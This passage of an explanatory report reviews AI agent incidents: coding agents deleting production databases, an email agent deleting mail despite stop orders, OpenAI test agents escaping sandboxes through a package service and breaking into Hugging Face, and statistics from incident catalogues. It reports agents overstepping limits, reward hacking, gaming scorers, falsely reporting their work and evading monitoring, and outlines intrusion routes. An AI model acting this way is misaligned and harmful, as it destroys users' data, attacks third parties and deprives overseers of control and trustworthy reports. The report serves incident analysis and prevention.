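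The two accounts of the outcome differ mainly because Crane wrote first. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane posted on Sunday that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had recovered the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gave ABC News the same figure, while SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* puts it at about an hour. Crane's article has the faults of something written in a crisis. He complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, although he quotes a reply from Cooper near the beginning.

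Both are partly right about the token. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or a single project or environment, and says that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. A token for staging alone would probably have prevented the loss. But none of these scopes limits what a token can do within them, so Crane could not have chosen one that could only manage domains. Railway's only other option, OAuth, allows finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside apps.

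Some retellings introduced errors that affect the lesson. By Crane's account, PocketOS had assigned the agent only to staging. But Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS used it on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave it access to production. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key, though the database was on Railway. A reader of these versions might conclude that a team is safe if it assigns its agents only to staging.

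The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry dated 27 April, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But 30 hours was roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's article, and PocketOS had its data back by the date of the entry.

### What a 48-hour delay covers

Railway changed its API so that every deletion now waits 48 hours, as deletions in the dashboard already did. It also delays the deletion of backups. The 48-hour wait would have been ample at PocketOS, where Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes.

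The delay protects against deletion of a volume, but not against changes to the data inside it. *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, by denseflux, describes an agent that connected a new service to the production database by mistake, and the service overwrote the data. Railway's support bot replied that the company does not restore data after actions of this kind. The customer who posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* had erased tables with a database command and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS, but was told that the two scenarios were very different. The delay also expires, and in *Database lost*, pig113-collab was told that data is unrecoverable after 48 hours, or immediately if someone forces the deletion.

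Backups need a similar check, to see whether a copy would survive the loss of the volume. The daily, weekly and monthly schedules in Railway's *Backups* determine only how recent the copy is.

Railway's own agent, by contrast, only stages destructive changes, and the user must apply them. danniel-porto's *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* reported that the agent had wiped a production volume. The reply pointed out that the screenshots marked the deletion as discarded, so it had never taken effect. The agent had proposed much the same step as the agent at PocketOS, but here the harness did not carry it out.

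### An instruction lost from an inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had let an OpenClaw agent manage a small test inbox for weeks, with good results. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

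Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction of the session's history, which lost her instruction. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, in which case weeks of success there could not have revealed the problem.

Yue's screenshots show her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She told it to stop three times in the next three minutes, but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. The lost instruction may explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued. The screenshots don't show whether her messages failed to reach the model during the run or the model disregarded them. No check outside the model required her approval before a deletion.

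CoClaw notes that nothing in the public record independently confirms the role of compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files before the incident, but told another user that she might have missed something. A leftover instruction could therefore have been the cause, and it would need a different fix from an instruction lost during compaction.

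Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted Yue's "entire inbox". The smaller figure fits the screenshots better, because one of the commands they show excludes recent mail and any emails on a list to keep. Yue does not say in the quoted posts whether she got the emails back.

### What the cases have in common

| | Agent's choice | Permission it held | Missing check | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
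| **Replit** | Ran destructive database commands during a freeze | Write access to the only database | A separate database for development | Rollback possible, though the agent denied it |
| **DataTalks.Club** | Swapped the state file, then ran the destroy command | Control of the live AWS infrastructure | A person reading the list of deletions | Snapshots deleted; AWS found a hidden copy |
| **PocketOS** | Searched for a token and deleted a volume | An account-wide token | A delay or confirmation in Railway's API | Deleted or hidden with the volume; offsite copy survived |
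| **OpenClaw** | Deleted emails instead of suggesting deletions | Access to the mailbox through the shell | Approval enforced outside the model | Recovery not reported |

Three of the agents acted on the wrong target, while Yue's agent acted on the right inbox but without her permission. In one of the three cases the development database was also the live one, in another the state file listed the wrong infrastructure, and in the third the agent at PocketOS apparently took the volume for part of staging. That last detail comes from the agent's own "confession", which is unreliable evidence, and The Verge advised caution for this reason in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*. In all three cases, someone reading the command in a hurry could not have known from it alone that live data was at stake.

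The PocketOS incident is the clearest case of an over-broad token, because nobody had given the agent that token or intended it for deletions. The other three agents used access that their users or platform had given them for the work.

Yue's written instruction seems to have dropped out of the agent's context. Lemkin's freeze and PocketOS's rules also failed to stop the agents, though the accounts don't show whether Lemkin's agent still had the freeze in its context when it acted. At DataTalks.Club, the agent broke no instruction that Grigorev reports, and he consented to the destructive command. A model that followed instructions perfectly might have prevented the other three losses but not his.

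All four agents could carry out the deletion immediately. A delay would have helped even the owners who misunderstood what was happening, because they can see their mistake when a live site fails. Grigorev thought he was removing duplicates until he saw that the course platform was down.

### The dispute over blame

Crane blames Cursor, but he blames Railway more because its faults affected every customer with live data there. He rejects the reply that he should have used a better model, because he had paid for the most capable one on offer and written safety rules for it. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but in his view its rule was only text that the model was supposed to obey. He leaves the model's own responsibility for another time.

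Cooper told ABC News it was a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, which blames the model and the customer. His colleague Abdelwahab also says the agent misjudged its task, but admits Railway's token page steered people towards too much access. Tom's Hardware reads the post as an admission of some culpability. Madden (2026), whose company Prisma makes database tools, goes further in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* and blames such disasters on tools rather than agents.

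Others blame the user. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that Crane himself was criticised. Yue called her own case a "rookie mistake", and Grigorev wrote that the loss was his fault. Tom's Hardware attributes Grigorev's case to improper supervision. A commenter on dsr12's discussion thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026) objected that Terraform has two steps precisely so that users can check the plan before applying it. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* is less critical, and describes a chain of small decisions that sounded reasonable.

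These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each loss needed several conditions, and different parties controlled them. At PocketOS, the agent should have asked before looking for another credential, whatever that credential could do. Better training by Anthropic or stricter controls in Cursor could make agents less likely to search without asking. Crane could have kept the token off the disk and a recent backup somewhere else. Only Railway could add a delay to its API. Crane's complaint is strongest about the missing delay, and Railway in effect conceded the point when it changed the API within days.

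Grigorev is more responsible for his loss than Crane is for his, since he overruled Claude's advice to keep the two projects apart and let it run commands after the first warning sign. But he blames the agent too little. He had supplied the old state file for comparison, and Claude put it into use without making sure he knew.

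## Case reports of agents that entered other organisations' systems

The agents at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS destroyed data belonging to the people using them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI later reconstructed the events in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI also let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning at its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the fullest account of why the agents attacked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and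 Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

### The test

In the benchmark ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but it could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own network.

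About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards.

Many of the tasks have no proper solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so the agents that looked for help were mostly stuck on tasks they could not solve.

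### From a missing file to an intrusion

The behaviour started during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, which made the task impossible in a way OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files, failed, and left a stray file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database it could not reach, and left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it.

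Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using Artifactory as a message board. They could do this without breaking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credential. The table of events in OpenAI's report dates the first file written by an agent to 20 April, so the misuse may have begun before the tasks the report describes.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
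|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | No response reported |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network for open services | An alert led responders to the ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
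| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the administrator access, rebuilt the service and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | Started new ExploitGym runs | Allowed the evaluations to resume |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and collected exposed keys | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response reported |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert led responders to stop the evaluation |
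| 20 July | | Connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The agents got in by uploading datasets to Hugging Face, whose servers process them automatically. They prepared the datasets so that a server first disclosed secrets and later ran their commands. They then used credentials they found on the servers to reach other systems. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running their first command on one server process to having administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together, in less than 13 hours.

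The agents ran code on 41 of these processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They also held credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and verified that its published software was clean. On 16 July it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials, and it reported the case to the police.

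### About 1,200 agents on a message board

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate sandbox. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. When it began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and over 90 per cent of them soon joined in.

Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. Agents that were nearly out of budget volunteered for experiments that would ruin their own chances, so that the rest could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it had run for a very long time. An estimate of what a single run can do would therefore have understated the danger.

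The accounts differ on what the agents were after. In a later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face suggests that they expected to find the benchmark's solutions on its servers. OpenAI also describes an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it.

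The researchers had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. When asked for each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not check these labels in detail and say the two motives often overlapped, so the accounts differ less than they appear to. The difference still matters for prevention, because moving the answer keys elsewhere would not have removed the agents' interest in the scorer.

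The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI ran no such check, so submitting the flags would have earned the agents full marks.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

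A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they saw no way to do it. A reporting channel would be easy to add to an evaluation, though nothing in this case shows that the agents would have used it.

These findings about motives are less certain than the message counts, which come from a copy of the board. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and only six days at OpenAI. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, although all the falsifications the researchers noticed were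 small tests.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published text. It did not pay for the work, but it supplied model access that the researchers value at about $400,000. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after an accident, required by law if companies will not offer it. Wijk and colleagues say they took care not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

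### Where the threat model failed

OpenAI had considered the danger that an agent might connect to forbidden addresses, and it blocked direct connections. But the agents could contact Artifactory, which could contact the internet. Artifactory became a confused deputy, much like the compiler at Tymshare. It had permission to fetch packages from outside, and agents without that permission got it to fetch other things.

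This required flaws in Artifactory, some of which JFrog did not know about. Goel's threat model assumes that the agent is benign but fallible and that the infrastructure works as designed, and neither assumption held here. OpenAI was testing how well its models find and exploit flaws, so it had good reason to treat every program within their reach as a possible target, though it would be unfair to expect it to know about every flaw in another company's software.

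OpenAI also assumed that the agents were isolated from each other. Their sandboxes were separate, but they all used one package service, which JFrog had not built to hide one user's activity from another. The shared credential also let agents write files that others could read, and on 26 June agents used the credential as the starting point for gaining administrator rights.

Early in July, OpenAI sensibly removed the shared credential from new workloads, but on 8 July the agents set up another board using only the access they needed to install packages. A narrower credential could not separate the agents as long as they could all write to the same place on the service.

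The agents got from the open internet into Hugging Face by using exposed user keys. They found 14 working keys in a public dataset, all with permission to write to the site. Unlike the thieves in the Nx attack, they did not have to steal the keys from anyone's computer.

A user's key should only let its holder act as that user. The agents gained much wider access because Hugging Face's servers ran code from an uploaded dataset and held credentials for other systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes most of the damage after that point to exposed service credentials, and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials, which would apply equally to a human intruder.

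### Warnings that changed little

By 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, responders at OpenAI knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route across the network. An internal team had seen similar activity about a month earlier. Yet OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know during the repairs of 5 and 6 July that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI's report does not explain why the information did not reach them.

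OpenAI treated the problem as a software flaw. It reported the flaw to JFrog, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It did not change what made agents look for a route, and they found another less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

OpenAI's monitoring then missed the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, in which agents running a different internal model used signing keys left over from the earlier activity. Between the alert at 12:03 UTC and 17:37, when responders began to stop the evaluation, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store.

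While investigating that alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its systems, and its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

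Hugging Face had noticed the attack sooner. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. Its staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

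### Security, training or incident response

People who look at the incident as a security failure see little new in the methods. The SANS Internet Storm Center considers only the attacker's speed and autonomy new. Hugging Face similarly says, in a passage that Willison quotes, that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more damaging for defenders. Willison concludes that the best models, without extra guardrails, will find an exploit if one exists. If he is right, a company should secure its test environment on the assumption that the agents inside will try to leave.

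That reading doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI's review of earlier training found many cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a certain time, but the site had no control for this, so the agent took over the machine to change the time and was also rewarded.

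During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents became more likely to probe systems outside their task. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but more of them involved serious matters such as sharing data. These trends fit the explanation that training taught the model to break out when it was stuck, but they do not prove it, because OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it reviewed the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues' work did not cover the causes in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to examine the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them, ideally with independent researchers.

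OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination looks less rare given OpenAI's own findings that over a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, persistence was a training goal, and agents had been leaving each other notes since May.

The failure is easiest to establish in OpenAI's response. OpenAI could have stopped the run on 27 June, and kept the evaluations closed until it understood the message board, without any new technique. It concedes that early signals could have led to an earlier response, and a company has little reason to admit that unless it is true. Stopping would not have corrected the model's behaviour, but it would have given OpenAI time to do so.

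OpenAI notes that the research model was in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. The unclosed security gap was therefore part of the environment in which the model learned. This may be one reason it rebuilt the board so quickly in July, although OpenAI also found improvised communication elsewhere in training.

OpenAI has since begun to monitor the written reasoning of models in training and evaluation. It says this system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. Under an accompanying rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule may matter more than the monitoring, because the alert of 27 June shows that an alert alone is not enough. OpenAI has also stopped relying on any single barrier around such tests.

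### Similar behaviour in other companies' models

OpenAI's case is the largest on record. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and says that Anthropic has reported agents leaving their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed further incidents that involved misconfigured evaluations. These differ from OpenAI's case because an agent may not have to break a boundary that somebody forgot to set up. Checking before each test what the agent can contact would then matter more than finding flaws in software.

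Improvised message boards have also been reported in incidents that involved agents from companies other than OpenAI, according to Wijk and colleagues. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports a related finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. All five leading models that the institute examined tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, at rates between 8 and 14 per cent. These are not rates of intrusion, because most ways of cheating do not involve another organisation's systems, but they make it harder to attribute the behaviour to one unusual model.

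### How far a test without safeguards applies to ordinary use

A company's use of a coding agent differs from OpenAI's tests in nearly every way that mattered. The company does not ask the agent to hack anything, set it tasks known to be impossible or run thousands of copies for days. The public versions of OpenAI's models also come with classifiers and with system prompts containing instructions to stay within bounds, and Codex has an optional reviewer model.

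After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the system prompt and harness that OpenAI uses for Codex, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. This is a preliminary result from the company's own test, and OpenAI does not publish the original rate. Even after such a large reduction, the behaviour can still occur when tens of thousands of agents are running. In the incident, finding the 14 keys and discovering how to make a Hugging Face server disclose its secrets each took only one agent.

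OpenAI also ran its reviewer model on records of the attack, and reports that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. The agents in those records were not trying to get past this reviewer, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform against an agent that tries something else when blocked. As Nasr and colleagues showed for prompt injection, a defence that does well against old attacks can still fail against new ones.

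The case is more informative about deliberate attackers. A criminal with an open model doesn't have to use any safeguards, so a test with safeguards off is close to the real conditions of such an attack. When Hugging Face published its first account, it thought it might be dealing with an attacker of this kind. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents soon.

The May events are probably the most relevant to ordinary users. An agent completing a spreadsheet could not open the files it needed, so it tried to get them through another program. Similarly, the agent at PocketOS encountered a credential mismatch and searched for a token. Neither agent had a hacking task or instructions from an attacker. The two cases do not show how often agents do this, but they give users a reason to check what an agent could access if its task turned out to be impossible.

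## What catalogues of incidents count

Kumar and colleagues include the Replit deletion and EchoLeak in their Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue of 487 public disclosures. They label the Replit deletion as realised harm because a customer lost data, and EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody has documented harm to a customer. A catalogue can show which failures recur across hundreds of reports, but its totals depend on classification rules like this one.

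Three other collections cover some of the same subject matter. Wang and colleagues gathered 199 eligible incidents for ROGUE-AI, their system for rerunning reported incidents. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, all about the misuse of files. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects 547 failures of coding tools during ordinary work.

### Sources, rules and labels

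| Collection | Sources | What qualifies | One entry | Who labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry (487) | 17 channels, including security advisories, threat reports, and press and legal records | An AI system acts, an attacker targets it, or a person acts on its output | An event, a campaign or a flaw | One curator; a second person checked every record |
| ROGUE-AI catalogue (199) | Six rounds of web searches | An action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal | An incident | Two models; a third settled most disagreements |
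| File-misuse study (290) | GitHub issues (205), social media, forums, blogs and a database of flaws | An agent misused its file access, or a flaw would allow it | A report, without duplicates | Researchers, helped by an agent whose labels they reviewed |
| Coding-failure study (547) | GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools | Unintended harm during ordinary use | An issue, without duplicates | Three people |

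The registry counts a whole campaign as one record, however many people it affects. The Nx attack, which leaked the secrets of more than 1,700 users, therefore counts the same as the loss of one customer's database at Replit. Percentages of records don't measure how many people were affected.

The collections also overlap. The Replit deletion is in at least two of them, and both studies that rely on GitHub issues cover Claude Code. Adding the four totals would probably count some events twice.

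Press reports need checking before they enter a catalogue. Wang and colleagues' AI agents compared 253 reported incidents with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's postmortem or a victim's account. They corrected 76 records, found two that the sources contradicted, and could not confirm another seven. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

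Kumar and colleagues require a source they can open and a quotation that establishes the event. This proves that someone made the claim, but not that every detail is right. Their second reviewer could see the curator's labels, so they do not report how often two people would have agreed independently. Al Hasan and Biswas did measure agreement, and two annotators who had trained on 100 issues matched the first author's labels almost perfectly on 69 others. The three therefore read the issues in the same way, but a user's account of what went wrong may still be mistaken.

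### Demonstrated attacks and real damage

In the registry, 92 of the 110 attacks or attempted attacks in the wild caused harm, as did 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker. The other 285 records are flaws that researchers disclosed to vendors and attacks they demonstrated, and only five of these caused harm. In one of the five, code from a research demonstration ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

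Overall, 184 of the 487 records (38 per cent) involve realised harm. This share depends heavily on how much researchers publish. If they had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with harm equally rare among them, the share would be about 24 per cent without any change in what happened to users.

The ROGUE-AI catalogue shows the same divide by cause. Of its 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in the wild, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 came from vendors' evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild.

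The most common causes of real-world harm were a wrong target (23 incidents) and unchecked authority (21). Wang and colleagues use "unchecked authority" for cases where an agent did roughly what its user asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or held for confirmation. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 incidents.

Prompt injection may do more harm in practice than incident catalogues show, because owners notice a deleted database far more readily than a leak like EchoLeak. Demonstrations, in contrast, underrepresent accidents, because researchers look for flaws that an attacker could use. All but one of the 89 demonstrated attacks involve an adversary.

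### How much of the harm involves an attacker

The two catalogues seem to differ on how often harmful incidents involve an attacker. In the registry, attacks account for half of the records with realised harm. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, 62 of the 72 incidents with harm in the wild (86 per cent) had no attacker.

Their different inclusion rules could explain this. Kumar and colleagues include attacks on AI systems in which the system took no action, and harm that followed when a person acted on a model's output. Wang and colleagues include only harm from an action the agent chose. The first three rows of the table narrow the registry step by step, using figures from Kumar and colleagues' tables.

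| Records with realised harm | Attack in the wild | No attacker | Disclosure or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole registry | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| Registry, only where the system acted | 44 | 77 | 3 |
| Registry, only where a generative system acted | 44 | 34 | 3 |
| ROGUE-AI catalogue, harm in the wild | 10 | 62 | – |

Limiting the registry to systems that acted removes 48 attacks and only 10 failures without an attacker. Failures without an attacker then make up 62 per cent of the harm, much closer to Wang and colleagues' result.

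But the registry also covers machines that act in the physical world without a generative model, while Wang and colleagues study only agents built on language models. These machines account for none of the attacks but 43 of the harmful failures that had no attacker. If they are also excluded, attacks are again in the majority. The two restrictions largely cancel out, so the difference in scope does not explain the disagreement.

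Another inclusion rule may explain some of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents in which an agent did what its malicious owner wanted, whereas the registry has a category for misuse. The published tables do not show how many of the registry's 44 attacks were misuse of this kind. The registry would match the ROGUE-AI proportions only if all but five or six were, which seems unlikely.

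The ten campaigns from threat reports matter less, because adding all of them to the ROGUE-AI count would give 20 attacks, compared with 62 incidents without an attacker.

Labelling errors could also change the proportion of attacks. A model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, and in 66 of them it agreed on whether there was an attacker. If the other six were all attacks that the first labels had missed, and the ten campaigns were counted as well, attacks would still make up only 32 per cent of the total.

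The rest of the gap probably comes from where and when the researchers looked. Kumar and colleagues searched threat intelligence and supply-chain reports, which deal mainly with attackers, and their records go back to 2022. Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents start in January 2025. Of these, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in 2026 (up to October), while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. The published totals are not detailed enough to separate the effect of the sources from that of the period covered.

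Where harm followed from a generative agent's own action, no attacker was involved in 42 per cent of cases in one collection and 86 per cent in the other. Both figures are large enough to justify defences against harm that involves no attacker, but too imprecise to be a basis for dividing a security budget.

### What happened to the files

Zhong and colleagues divided their 290 reports, which give more detail about the damage, into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that showed an attack path, and 83 weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. Their impact figures cover the incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports that did not give the relevant fact.

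Agents overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44 per cent of these reports, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. In 42 per cent, the harm reached beyond the project folder. In one case, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with the user's other server settings and tokens.

Afterwards, 68 per cent of the agents carried on as if nothing had happened. Another 21 per cent acknowledged the damage, and 11 per cent gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. Most users (83 per cent) noticed the harm immediately.

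The loss was permanent in 40 per cent of the reports in which recoverability was known, including 17 per cent in which users lost only part of the data. Repair took substantial effort in 29 per cent and was easy in 31 per cent.

These percentages do not measure how likely each outcome is after an accident. Someone who restores a file in a minute has little reason to write about it, so easy recoveries are probably under-reported. The figures also mix real losses with demonstrated exploits. This matters most for leaked secrets, because researchers, rather than victims, reported the leaks that went unnoticed.

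The causes overlap as well. Zhong and colleagues found the harness at fault in 218 of the 290 reports, the model in 168 and the user's review of approvals in 105. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Zhong and colleagues can assign several causes to a case like this, whereas Wang and colleagues assign each incident only the cause closest to the agent's decision. A weak harness can therefore contribute to many of the incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue without being counted.

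### Failures in ordinary coding work

Al Hasan and Biswas exclude attackers by definition, so their study can't help establish how common attacks are, but it is useful for the range of failures it covers. They began with 16,586 GitHub issues, used three language models to select 789 candidates, and confirmed 547 of them by hand.

The agent broke an explicit instruction in 221 of the 547 cases, destroyed something in 134 and got around an access control in 100. In 86 cases it claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. A case can count under several headings.

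Some of this damage would be easy to miss in a catalogue of deletions. One developer asked Claude Code to set up a cloud database for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose an enterprise version at $375 a month without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. Another developer told an agent to add code without changing any existing code. It changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely claimed to have reversed the change.

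The study also records what contributed to each failure:

- In 244 cases, the agent lost sight of a constraint while pursuing the main task.
- In 141, it treated a secret or a security-critical file like any other.
- In 136, it acted on a false picture of the system. One agent relied on project notes that were eight days old and proposed to rebuild a login system that already worked.
- In 134, it misconfigured a tool or service.
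- In 122, it took a shortcut that made an error disappear, such as commenting out the code that failed.

These are interpretations of users' reports. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the lost constraints to the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight the model gives each piece of its context, but nobody can establish that from a GitHub issue. They tried to separate faults of the model from faults of the surrounding software in only 15 cases, and assigned nine to the model and six to the software.

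More than 65 per cent of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. As Al Hasan and Biswas say, their data cannot be used to work out the probability of failure for any task. Developers may ask agents to fix bugs far more often than to write documentation, so bug fixing could account for the most failures even if it were safer than average. Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude at one point that permission to change a codebase makes serious failure more likely, which is plausible but doesn't follow from their data.

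They rate 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity. This share is weak evidence of how severe a typical failure is, because they left out bugs without operational impact and people are more likely to report serious damage.

### Why the counts give no failure rate

The number of reports that reach a catalogue depends on three quantities:

reports = sessions × share of sessions that fail × share of failures that become public

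The number of incidents in a catalogue depends on how much people use agents, how often agents fail and how likely people are to publicise a failure. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, incidents without an attacker increased almost sixfold between 2025 and 2026. If people used agents three times as much and were twice as likely to publicise a failure, the count would rise sixfold with no change in how often agents fail.

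In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, contrasts AI with aviation, where governments collect accident records and know how safe flying is per mile. No catalogue of agent incidents has an equivalent of miles flown. Kumar and colleagues point out that even in aviation, NASA warns that its collection of voluntary reports cannot show how often problems occur.

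Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal by a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent incidents and keep detailed records of them. This would make more failures public, but calculating how often agents fail would also require the companies to disclose how much people use them.

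For now, the contents of these catalogues depend heavily on who chooses to publish. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the live version of Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, accepts submissions from anyone with a primary source. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that there may be much more severe cases that companies have kept quiet about or failed to notice.

A company can also look worse because it has many users who report problems openly. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, 53 of the 199 incidents involve Anthropic's products, 50 involve OpenAI's and 22 involve Google's. Wang and colleagues think these counts probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI include incidents from their own evaluations.

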